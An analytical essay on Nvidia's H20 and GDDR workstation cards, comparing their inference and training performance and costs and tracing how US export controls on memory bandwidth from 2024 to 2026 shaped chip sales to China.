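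Liu finds that an H20 cluster runs out of memory capacity before it runs out of arithmetic, but this result comes from a different way of storing the KV cache. In Liu's layout, every chip holds a full copy of the cache, so the cluster is full at about 70 conversations of 8,000 tokens. Ant Group's engineers divide the conversations among the chips, with 48 on each chip, for 768 in all. Liu estimates that arithmetic starts to take longer than reading the weights at roughly 225 conversations, well below Ant Group's 768.

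The same software has run DeepSeek's model on H100s. LMSYS, the group behind the SGLang serving software, reports in *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) that each server of eight H100s handled 52,300 input tokens per second in prefill and 22,300 output tokens per second in decode. Ant Group's figures for eight H20s are 16,500 and 5,700, so the H100s were 3.2 times as fast at prefill and 3.9 times as fast at decode.

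The two tests differ in ways that favour the H100. The H100 test used prompts of 2,000 tokens, against 4,096 for the H20, and its operators spread the model over more chips. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek's own service averages 1,850 output tokens per second on each H800, or 2.6 times Ant Group's best result on the H20. In both comparisons, the H20 is far behind at decode when it serves this model to many people. DeepSeek's arithmetic-heavy attention makes the gap wider than it would be for most models.

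The H20 does much better with a single user. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (August 2026) reported results for a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights. Eight H20s of the later, 141 GB version generated up to 271 tokens per second for one conversation. The best published figure for Nvidia's much newer B300 was 383.7 tokens per second, 1.42 times as high. The B300 has 1.67 times the H20's memory bandwidth. It also has about 46 times the peak arithmetic at the precisions in use, but nearly all of the extra arithmetic was of no use for this task.

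The team chose 96 GB chips for prefill and 141 GB chips for decode, where the caches take up most of the memory. Prefilling a million-token prompt took 43.7 seconds on 32 chips.

| Team | Model | Chip | Conversations per chip | Output tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | H20, 96 GB | 12 | 423 | 35 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | H20, 96 GB | 32 | 675 | 21 |
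| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | H20, 96 GB | 48 | 714 | 15 |
| LMSYS | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | H20, 141 GB | 1 shared by 8 chips | 34 | 271 |
| LMSYS | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | H20, 141 GB | 16 | 584 | 36 |
| LMSYS | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | H20, 141 GB | 32 | 703 | 22 |

### Price and the choice of chip

A slower chip can still be better value if it costs less. In *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable*, StepFun put 2025 cloud rental prices at $0.80 an hour for an H20 and $2 for an H800. At those prices, an 8-bit operation costs 2.7 times as much on the H20 as on the H800, but reading a byte from memory costs a third as much.

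From these figures one can work out which tasks are cheaper on which chip. The H800's cost is set by memory traffic up to its ridge point, and the H20's by arithmetic once a task passes 74 operations per byte. The two are equal at

(2 ÷ 0.80) × (296 ÷ 3.35) ≈ 221 operations per byte.

Below that, the H20 is cheaper, even though the H800 becomes faster at 88. The crossover depends on rental prices. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* puts the H100 at $1.55 an hour from specialist cloud companies. If an H20 still cost $0.80 an hour, the crossover against an H100 would be about 171.

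Attention in Qwen3's mixture-of-experts model does 32 operations per byte of cache at 8 bits, by StepFun's count. Step-3 does 128 and DeepSeek-V3 does 512. Adding StepFun's estimates for attention and for the other layers gives a theoretical decode cost per million tokens:

| Model | Tokens of context | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 8,000 | $0.195 | $0.107 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32,000 | $0.730 | $0.286 |
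| Step-3 | 8,000 | $0.063 | $0.080 |
| Step-3 | 32,000 | $0.191 | $0.154 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8,000 | $0.068 | $0.164 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32,000 | $0.211 | $0.496 |

These figures are lower bounds, since StepFun assumes that chips run at peak speed and that communication takes no time. In these estimates, the H20's effect on cost depends heavily on the model. It more than halves the cost of long conversations with Qwen3 32B but more than doubles it with DeepSeek-V3. StepFun's cheapest arrangement for its own model uses H20s for attention and H800s for everything else, and costs $0.129 per million tokens with 32,000 tokens of context.

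### Training on H20s

There is little evidence that anyone has trained a large model from scratch on H20s. The usual example is Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese technology company Tencent. IFP cites Tencent's public code repository, which mentions H20s in connection with training, but the instructions there cover only fine-tuning, a much smaller job in which a developer adjusts an existing model. IFP also cites an outside analysis of how Tencent trained the model, but says only that Tencent "may have" used H20s.

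Training Hunyuan-Large reportedly required 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which IFP estimates would have taken four to nine months on H20s. IFP assumed fewer than about 2,700 chips, the most that a Chinese company could put in one cluster without breaking an American rule on supercomputers. The nine-month figure corresponds to chips working at 40% of their peak. At the same percentage of peak, 2,700 H100s would need about 38 days.

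At equal efficiency, the penalty is the ratio of arithmetic speeds, 6.7. It could be smaller in practice because the H20's memory and links are fast relative to its arithmetic, so the processor should spend less time idle. Prefill resembles the forward pass of training, so it gives a rough indication of the size of this effect. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 do about 74 billion operations on their weights for each token, so Ant Group's prefill speed amounts to 52% of the H20's peak 8-bit arithmetic, and the LMSYS result amounts to 24% of the H100's. If training showed the same difference in efficiency, the penalty would be about 3.2.

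An estimate of three to seven H20s to match one H800 in training seems reasonable. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 H800s, according to a footnote in IFP's piece. The same number of H20s would have needed six to thirteen months. To finish on time, DeepSeek would have needed 6,500 to 13,700 H20s, which would cost $80–160 million at $12,000 each. That is expensive, but the chip can still be used for training, and large Chinese companies were ordering H20s by the hundred thousand.

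Reinforcement learning suits the H20 better, since much of the work is decode.

### Sales and users

Nvidia began taking orders for the H20 in February 2024 at around $12,000 per chip, Wccftech reports, and TweakTown dates mass production to the second quarter of that year. In July, TechNode (2024) reported a SemiAnalysis forecast of more than one million H20s and over $12 billion in revenue for 2024. That forecast is consistent with IFP's later estimate that about a million were in China by April 2025. It is also consistent with Nvidia's *Segment Information*, which shows $25.0 billion in revenue across all products from customers headquartered in China in the year to January 2025.

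Demand rose again in early 2025 as Chinese companies adopted DeepSeek's models. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed orders worth at least $16 billion, which IFP converts to about 1.3 million chips. In published accounts, customers mostly use the H20 to run models. Ant Group's engineers describe very large clusters that the company uses for inference, and Liu, who works for the insurer Taikang, models a production cluster of 16 H20s serving DeepSeek-V3.2.

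On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter that ended that month, equal to about 380,000 chips at the 2024 price. It also reported a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia shares rise on strong Q1 earnings, despite export control headwinds*.

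H20 sales to China never recovered. Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the following quarter, Fortune (2025) reports. The US government reversed its policy in July, but Chinese companies were then told to stop ordering, according to Tom's Hardware. Sales under the licences that the US government granted in August brought in only about $60 million.

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping Hopper data-centre chips to China by November 2026. In the preceding quarter it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there, a category that can include the faster H200. The H20s already in China are still in use. LMSYS described them as widely deployed in August 2026, and its engineers were still finding large gains in software. On 32 chips with 32 conversations each, their changes raised output per chip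 from 320 to 703 tokens per second.

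## Export rules that set limits on memory bandwidth

The October 2023 thresholds did not cover memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 more bandwidth than the H100 and still sell it in China. US officials have since included memory bandwidth in three sets of controls, each of which uses it differently.

| Date | What officials measure | Limit | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Bandwidth of a memory stack for each square millimetre of its area | More than 2 GB/s per mm² | The seller of the memory needs a licence |
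| April 2025 | A chip's DRAM bandwidth, its input and output bandwidth, or the sum | 1,400, 1,100 or 1,700 GB/s | The seller of the chip needs a licence |
| January 2026 | A chip's TPP and its total DRAM bandwidth | 21,000 TPP or 6,500 GB/s | Officials normally refuse the licence |

### December 2024: a limit on HBM itself

The first limit applies to HBM that has not yet been packaged with a processor. Huawei and other Chinese companies design their own AI chips, but they relied on imported memory. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the controls of 2022 and 2023 had let Chinese firms keep buying HBM in huge volumes. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market. Samsung was Huawei's most important supplier.

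The rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), introduced a measure called memory bandwidth density. This is the bandwidth of a stack in GB/s divided by its area in square millimetres. Anything above 2 requires a licence for China, Macau and other places under an American arms embargo. The H100's five stacks supply 3,350 GB/s, or 670 GB/s each. To get down to a density of 2, each stack would have to cover

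670 ÷ 2 = 335 mm²,

which is about two-fifths of the area of the H100's very large processor. Nobody makes stacks that size, and the Bureau noted that every HBM stack then in production was over the limit.

A cap on the bandwidth of each stack would have been simpler but easy to get around. Under a cap of 500 GB/s, for example, a manufacturer could replace each 670 GB/s stack with two half-size stacks of 335 GB/s, and the finished chip would be just as fast. The actual rule would still cover both smaller stacks, because halving the area along with the bandwidth leaves the bandwidth density unchanged. The Bureau gave this as its reason for using density, since using more, smaller stacks would add little to the cost. It also expected the threshold to exclude ordinary consumer memory. The rule covers any DRAM above the threshold, including custom designs that depart from the industry's HBM standard.

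A second threshold, 3.3 GB/s per mm², separates old HBM from new. A company based in the United States or an allied country can sell HBM below this threshold without applying for a licence, on several conditions. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, the seller must ship it straight to the packaging plant, and the finished chip must generally stay below the American thresholds for arithmetic performance. If the packaging plant is not American or allied, it must return the finished chips to the seller, who counts the stacks in them. If the count is off by more than 1%, the seller must either explain the difference before shipping more or report it to the Bureau within 60 days.

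According to CSIS, the 3.3 threshold allows HBM2, which dates from 2016, and blocks HBM2e and everything after it. CSIS describes 3.3 as the point where the country-wide control starts, but in the regulation the control starts at 2, and 3.3 is the upper limit of the exception. For newer HBM, officials presume they will deny an application from a Chinese company and approve one from a foreign company's operation in China. The rule applies to Samsung and SK Hynix because both make their memory with American equipment.

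The stated aim of these rules was to slow China's efforts to build its own advanced AI chips, and they were not meant to separate inference from training. The Bureau of Industry and Security called HBM "critical to both AI training and inference at scale", reasoning that much of a faster processor's speed is wasted without faster memory. The same package restricted the etching machines that form the vertical connections in an HBM stack, to make it harder for Chinese manufacturers to replace imported HBM.

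The Bureau deliberately left a gap in the rule, which doesn't cover memory already packaged with a processor if the product's main function is processing. A Chinese company that could no longer buy six stacks of HBM3 could still buy an H20 with six stacks inside. The Bureau argued that the controls on finished chips dealt with that risk well enough. Those controls were based only on arithmetic speed and chip area, and the H20 was within their limits.

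CSIS wrote that cutting China off from HBM would be a "devastating blow" to its AI ambitions. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compares two forecasts of Chinese chip production in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected China to make 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, assuming that HBM would be the bottleneck and that Huawei would use all it could get. Bloomberg expected 600,000, plus 100,000 of the newer 910D. If Bloomberg is right, the memory shortage is limiting Chinese output much less than SemiAnalysis assumed.

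### April 2025: the letters to Nvidia, AMD and Intel

The government addressed finished chips four months later by writing to the manufacturers. Nvidia learned of a licence requirement on April 9, 2025, and wrote in its stock-market filing that it covered the H20 and "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". On April 14 officials told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely. Fortune (2025) reported that the same controls applied to the MI308, AMD's own chip for the Chinese market.

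Nvidia's filing describes the requirement without numbers. The numbers come from an email that Intel sent to its Chinese customers, which the Financial Times obtained. The Sun Daily's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* (2025) gives the three conditions, any one of which makes a licence necessary:

- total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more
- input and output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more
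- a total of 1,700 GB/s or more for the two together

TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) gives the same figures. Asia Business Daily's *NVIDIA and AMD Followed by Intel... US Expands Export Controls on China* does too, but it uses "over" where The Sun Daily uses "or more", so the accounts differ on whether the limits cover a chip at exactly 1,400 GB/s. All of them trace back to one newspaper's report of one company's email, which is weaker evidence than a published regulation would be.

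Nvidia's disclosure and Intel's email also appear to describe different limits. Read literally, Nvidia's sentence puts the memory limit at the H20's own 4,000 GB/s, while Intel's email puts it at about a third of that. A chip with 2,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and slow links would need an export licence under Intel's description but not under Nvidia's. Nvidia may have paraphrased its letter, or the two companies may have received different letters.

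The limit on the sum of memory and link bandwidth prevents a chip from coming close to both of the separate limits. A chip that uses almost the whole memory allowance, say 1,399 GB/s, has only about 300 GB/s left for links to other chips and to the host computer. If the links take 1,000 GB/s, less than 700 GB/s is left for memory.

The H20 came under export controls because its memory bandwidth is almost three times the limit. Its input and output bandwidth is probably just below the separate limit for that. Its links to other chips run at 900 GB/s, and a standard connection to the host computer adds about 128 GB/s, for a total of about 1,028 GB/s. Intel's Gaudi chips also exceeded the limits, according to Asia Business Daily.

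None of the three conditions concerns arithmetic speed. A chip with fast memory needs a licence however slowly it calculates, so this is the one American control aimed specifically at chips like the H20. Officials told Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, though one would expect the government to have cited inference as the reason for the control.

That reason goes back to 2022, when, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, the United States began restricting chips for Chinese supercomputers. On the day Nvidia announced the new requirement, IFP argued that Tencent had already put H20s in a facility used to train a large model, and that this very likely broke the supercomputer rule. That argument concerns training, or at least large clusters in general. The memory limit fits much better with IFP's other argument,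 that the H20 beat the H100 at inference.

The simplest explanation is that officials had decided to stop the H20 and set limits on the specifications in which it was strong. The limits do catch inference chips, but the public record doesn't show that anyone chose 1,400 GB/s based on how much bandwidth inference needs. The figure is well below the H20's bandwidth, which suggests that officials also wanted to stop Nvidia from releasing a slightly slower H20 in response. Nvidia later designed cards with GDDR memory that stayed under the limit.

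### Summer 2025: licences for the H20

Nvidia objected mainly that the ban would give the Chinese market to Huawei. By July 2025 the administration had largely come to agree and said it would start granting licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and said that the United States wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales in China.

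The reversal didn't require officials to change any of the limits. Nvidia still had to apply for a licence to sell an H20, but it could now expect to get one. Lutnick's justification ranked chips by overall strength and didn't depend on whether Chinese companies would use the H20 to train models or to run them.

The arrangement produced little money because licensed sales of the H20 were small. Critics also questioned whether the government could take a share, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

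### January 2026: total DRAM bandwidth enters the regulations

On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced case-by-case review for some chips exported to China. These chips already need a licence because of their arithmetic speed. To qualify for the review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The bureau previously applied a presumption of refusal to such applications, and it still does if a chip reaches either limit.

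The 1,400 GB/s limit from April 2025 determines whether a company has to apply for a licence, while the 6,500 GB/s limit from January 2026 determines how officials treat an application. The later limit is therefore not a looser version of the earlier one.

The Bureau defines total DRAM bandwidth as "the aggregate memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second between the IC" (the integrated circuit, in this case the processor) and its DRAM chips. Both HBM in the same package and GDDR on the circuit board count. SRAM doesn't count, so the Groq 3 LPU's 150 TB/s of SRAM bandwidth would add nothing to the total.

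The definition also covers DRAM that the processor reaches over a link, such as memory attached to another chip. The manufacturer must count this traffic either in total DRAM bandwidth or in interconnect bandwidth, a separate figure for everything that goes in and out of the chip. The January rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, so a chip could in principle read a lot of remote DRAM without getting any closer to the DRAM limit of 6,500 GB/s. Under the April 2025 limits, the same traffic would count towards the total of 1,700 GB/s.

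The two chips that the Bureau names as examples are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, with a TPP of 15,832, and its memory runs at 4.8 TB/s. AMD lists the MI325X at 1,307 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits and 6.0 TB/s, which gives

1,307 × 16 ≈ 20,900 TPP.

That is less than 1% below the limit, and the MI325X's bandwidth is 8% below the bandwidth limit. Officials seem to have started from the chips they meant to allow and set the limits just above them.

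| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth, GB/s | April 2025 memory limit | January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Above | Below both |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Above | Below both |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Above | Below both |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Above | Below both |
| MI455X | 161,000 | 23,300 | Above | Above both |

For all of these chips, the TPP limit alone would have given the same result. The bandwidth limit matters only for a chip with a moderate TPP and very fast memory. For example, an H200 refitted with six of the MI455X's HBM stacks would have about 11.7 TB/s of bandwidth and would no longer qualify, even though its TPP hadn't changed. The Bureau also requires that a chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. A company therefore can't design a new chip to fit just inside the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20 in 2023,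 so the bandwidth limit is even less likely to affect whether a chip qualifies.

This line separated stronger chips from weaker ones. The H200 would have been a strange choice if officials had wanted to let China run models but make it hard to train them. It has 1.2 times the H20's memory bandwidth and 6.7 times its arithmetic performance, so most of what China gains over the H20 is useful for training. Officials also wrote the licence conditions on the assumption that buyers will train models. For example, a cloud company's customers cannot share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application unless the Bureau agrees.

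Exports of a given chip to China also can't exceed half of what American customers have received. The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay American orders or use up manufacturing capacity that American customers need. It must also show how the buyer will keep out military users, including those who would rent the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The Bureau argued that these conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

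A day after the Bureau issued the rule, President Trump put a 25% import tariff on the H200 and the MI325X. Chips bound for China must enter the United States for testing, so the tariff works as a fee on exports. CNAS suggests that it could be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports. The H100 also qualifies for case-by-case review, but the H200 and MI325X are the only chips that both qualify and face the tariff. CNAS took this as a sign that the government meant to approve those two.

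CNAS's main criticism is that the limit on quantity allows far too many chips. It estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85% of them to American customers. Half of that is

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 chips.

Adding the MI325X brings the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, compared with the 390,000 that CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. CNAS considered this enough to train models that match or surpass the best American ones of the time. If the government also approved every other chip below the two limits, the total would rise to 2.3 million.

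CNAS also doubts that officials can enforce the conditions. A company such as Alibaba would have to screen its customers and report on them even when the Communist Party wanted otherwise, but Chinese law requires companies to help the military. It is also unclear how an exporter could honestly certify that sales to China do not reduce the supply for American buyers, since SK Hynix and Micron had already sold all the HBM they would make in 2026.

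The Bureau answers such doubts largely with procedures. Exporters must submit lists of remote users in China and six other countries, officials will routinely check what applicants certify, and the Bureau can disqualify a testing laboratory at any time. These checks seem adequate for confirming a chip's bandwidth, which a laboratory can measure before the chip leaves the United States. They are much weaker for finding out who uses the chip afterwards. CNAS concedes that if American computing power kept tripling every year while exports stayed fixed, the American lead would still grow.

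### What became of the H200

China was slow to accept the offer. CNAS reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told agents to block H200s, and that the government had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Officials were also discussing exemptions for universities and research.

Chinese buyers later spent $2.4 billion on Hopper products in one quarter of 2026. Even at the H20's old price of $12,000, that would have bought only 200,000 chips, and the H200 costs more. Sales that quarter were therefore less than a fourth of the 850,000 chips that CNAS thought the rule would allow.

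Nvidia had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China by November, according to Deccan Chronicle. Its forecast for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing products there, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). It had assumed the same in August. Nvidia can afford to be cautious because its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October.

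### Congress and the November 2026 rule

Members of Congress have tried to take some of these decisions away from the administration. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but it was not in the final bill in December. The certification about American orders in the January 2026 rule is a milder form of the same idea. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would let Congress review and block sales of AI chips to China, much as it can with weapons. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026, a week after the H200 rule. Both bills concern who gets powerful chips and who approves the sale, and neither aims to allow exports of inference chips while restricting training chips.

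The most recent rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, concerns data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies from abroad. It sets its threshold in total processing performance (TPP). The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no change to any bandwidth limit.

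## Graphics cards with GDDR memory used to run large models

Nvidia's RTX 4090 (2022) and RTX 5090 (2025) gaming cards have more than twice the H20's TPP, but only 25% and 45% of its memory bandwidth, respectively. They also have far less memory and no fast links to other cards. Such cards should be good at prefill and mediocre at decode, according to the roofline calculation. Chinese companies have nevertheless ordered millions of a closely related workstation card for inference, largely because it is among the best Nvidia products they can still buy.

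### Bandwidth per dollar

The table compares five GDDR cards with the H20. Nvidia advertises recent cards by "AI TOPS", which counts 4-bit operations with sparsity, so a card's TPP is twice that number. Nvidia lists 4,000 AI TOPS for the RTX PRO 6000 and 2,064 for the RTX PRO 5000, which gives TPPs of 8,000 and 4,128.

| Card | Memory | Bandwidth, GB/s | TPP | Price | GB/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
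| RTX 4090 | 24 GB GDDR6X | 1,008 | 5,284 | $1,599 at launch | 0.63 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB GDDR7 | 1,792 | 6,704 | $1,999 at launch | 0.90 |
| RTX PRO 5000 | 48 GB GDDR7 | 1,344 | 4,128 | $4,569 | 0.29 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB GDDR7 | 1,792 | 8,000 | $8,565 | 0.21 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 84 GB GDDR7 | 1,398 | Probably just under 4,800 | $11,400 | 0.12 |
| H20 | 96 GB HBM | 4,000 | 2,368 | $12,000 | 0.33 |

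The prices come from different years and kinds of sale. The PRO 5000 and PRO 6000 prices are a US reseller's launch prices, reported in CG Channel's *NVIDIA launches 72GB RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell GPU* (2025). The PRO 5500 price is for Chinese bulk orders in 2026, and the H20 price is from 2024.

At its launch price, an RTX 5090 offers 2.7 times as much bandwidth per dollar as an H20, but hardly anyone can buy one at that price now. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* describes a worldwide shortage, and the site has reported prices as high as $9,000. At $9,000, the card offers 0.20 GB/s per dollar, well below the H20.

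TechRadar's explanation is that Nvidia has a better use for the silicon. The RTX 5090 and the PRO 5500 use the same processor with the same number of working cores, but Chinese buyers pay 5.7 times the RTX 5090's launch price for the PRO 5500, the workstation version. Nvidia denies discontinuing the RTX 5090, but a company that builds the cards told the German overclocker der8auer that it could no longer order the processor and memory kits.

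The PRO 5500 uses GDDR, the cheaper kind of memory, but the table shows that a Chinese company pays about 2.7 times as much per GB/s for it as it would have paid for an H20 in 2024. Scarcity and export law affect these prices more than the cost of the memory does.

### Splitting a model across cards

The 70-billion-weight model from earlier sections takes up 70 GB at one byte per weight. Three RTX 4090s have 72 GB in total, which leaves 2 GB for the KV cache, less than a single 8,000-token conversation needs. Three RTX 5090s leave 26 GB. DeepSeek-V3, at roughly 700 GB, would need 30 RTX 4090s, 22 RTX 5090s, nine PRO 5500s or eight H20s for the weights alone.

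Owners of gaming cards often store the weights at about 4 bits instead of 8, usually with some loss of quality. The 70-billion-weight model then takes up 35 GB and fits on two cards. It also runs faster because the cards read half as much data for each token.

A larger model has to be split, and there are two common ways to do it. The simpler is to give each card some of the layers. With four RTX 5090s and a model of 80 layers, each card holds 20. A token passes through the first card's layers, then the second's, and so on. For a single user, only one card works at a time, so the ceiling is the same as if one card held everything:

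1,792 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 26 tokens per second

Adding cards doesn't raise this figure. With several users, the cards can work on different conversations at once, which raises total output, but each user still gets at most 26 tokens per second. The advantage of this method is that the cards exchange little data. At each handover, one card sends the next 8,192 numbers, about 16 kB.

The other way is to divide every layer among all the cards, so that they read their shares of the weights at the same time:

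4 × 1,792 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 102 tokens per second

The cards have to combine their partial results twice in every layer, or 160 times per token. They do this over PCIe, the standard connection between a card and the rest of a computer, whose fifth generation carries about 64 GB/s in each direction. The messages are small enough to transmit in less than a microsecond, so most of the delay comes from the fixed time needed to start each exchange and wait for the other cards. If an exchange takes 20 microseconds, the 160 exchanges add 3.2 milliseconds per token and the speed falls to 77 tokens per second. At 50 microseconds it falls to 56, about the same as one H20.

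The cards send much more data during prefill. For a 10,000-token prompt, each exchange involves 164 MB of results, and the usual method of combining them requires each of the four cards to send 1.5 times that amount. Over all 160 exchanges, each card sends 39 GB, which takes 0.6 seconds over PCIe and 0.09 seconds over the H20's links. The arithmetic takes four RTX 5090s about 1.7 seconds at 16 bits, so the slow links lengthen prefill by more than a third. The total of 2.3 seconds is still slightly better than the 2.5 seconds that four H20s would need, because the gaming cards calculate faster.

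All of these speeds are upper limits. A single card with slow memory can get fairly close to its limit, as the GDDR-based L4 did in Chen's tests. Systems with several cards also have delays from exchanging data between cards, which depend heavily on the software and on how the computer connects its cards.

Rebuilding a card is another way to get around its limited memory. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from the dead boards of banned cards and modify them by hand. An RTX 4090 rebuilt with 48 GB could store as much of a model as two ordinary ones, but it would read that memory no faster than before if the extra chips shared the existing data lines.

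### How Nvidia fitted cards to the rules

Graphics cards have to stay below the TPP limit of 4,800, which covers gaming products too, and the April 2025 bandwidth limit of 1,400 GB/s. The RTX 4090 exceeds the TPP limit and the RTX 5090 exceeds both. For China, Nvidia made the RTX 5090 D, which has all the cores of the RTX 5090 but does AI arithmetic more slowly. Its advertised speed is 2,375 trillion operations per second instead of 3,352, which gives a TPP of 4,750. The memory still ran at 1,792 GB/s, which became a problem when the bandwidth limit arrived. In August 2025 Nvidia replaced the card with the RTX 5090 D V2, which has 24 GB of memory and a 384-bit interface instead of 32 GB and 512 bits:

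384 lines × 28 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 1,344 GB/s

Nvidia also made a workstation card for China, the RTX 6000D, with 84 GB of GDDR7 and a reported bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies showed little interest in the card, hoping that Washington would approve something more powerful.

Lilly (2026) noted in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* that the RTX PRO 5500 appeared in September 2026 without a press release. It has the same memory capacity as the RTX 6000D, and its bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s is 2 GB/s below the limit.

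That narrow margin is almost certainly deliberate. PNY, which makes cards with Nvidia's processors, and ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026) both list a 416-bit memory interface. TechRadar's description of 28 memory chips, spread over both sides of the board, implies 448 bits. If each line ran at the RTX 5090's 28 gigabits per second, the bandwidth would be 1,456 GB/s at 416 bits and 1,568 GB/s at 448 bits. Both would exceed the limit, so Nvidia must be running the memory more slowly than on its gaming card.

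The slow links help too. ServerNews lists a PCIe 5.0 connection, which carries 128 GB/s in both directions together. That is far below the separate limit of 1,100 GB/s on input and output. Memory and PCIe together come to

1,398 + 128 = 1,526 GB/s,

compared with a limit of 1,700.

The card's TPP has to be estimated from related products. The PRO 5500 has 170 working streaming multiprocessors, which are blocks of cores. TechRadar gives 188 blocks for the PRO 6000 and 110 for the PRO 5000, so those cards have a TPP of about 43 and 38 per block. At the same rates, the PRO 5500 would have a TPP of 6,400 to 7,200 and would need a licence. Nvidia is selling it as compliant with the rules, so the company has presumably slowed the AI arithmetic by at least a quarter, as it did on the RTX 5090 D. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* predicts performance comparable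 to the RTX 5090, which may be right for graphics but is unlikely for AI.

| Card | TPP (licence at 4,800) | Bandwidth, GB/s (licence at 1,400) | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,284 | 1,008 | No |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,792 | No |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 1,792 | No |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 4,750 | 1,344 | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 8,000 | 1,792 | No |
| RTX PRO 5500 | Probably just under 4,800 | 1,398 | Yes |

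The card's status also depends on how Nvidia markets it, because the limits on performance density apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centres. The PRO 5500's processor measures about 750 mm², so a TPP just under 4,800 would give it a density of about 6.4. At that density, a data-centre chip needs a licence but a workstation card doesn't. However, TechRadar describes the PRO 5500 as built for rack-mounted workstations, and the largest buyers are cloud companies.

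Nvidia's designs also suggest that the April 2025 letters set the memory limit at 1,400 GB/s, as Intel's email says, rather than at the H20's own bandwidth. If the limit were the H20's bandwidth, Nvidia would have had no reason to slow down the memory on a workstation card.

### The orders of 2026

In October 2026, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three Chinese companies had ordered more than three million PRO 5500s. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million. Nvidia had told its partners that they might receive only 5–10% of what they asked for. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards worldwide in 2027.

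Stan writes that the companies mainly want the cards for inference. They were still short of computing power and had lost hope that the US government would soon allow anything better. Nvidia told them to expect samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. Two of the sources expected Nvidia to give much of its manufacturing capacity to Rubin, its next data-centre platform.

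Two weeks later Bloomberg reported even smaller early deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* gives Bloomberg's figure as "some tens of thousands", or about 1% of the orders, over the next few months. This is consistent with the earlier estimate because it covers a much shorter period. One large buyer internally projects that total deliveries will reach 700,000 by the end of 2027, according to a summary of Bloomberg's report in Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026). That would be about 12% of the six million cards on order. Nvidia did not confirm any of these volumes.

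All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the orders are a poor guide to what the companies will use, because customers who expect to receive a tenth of what they request have a reason to request more than they need.

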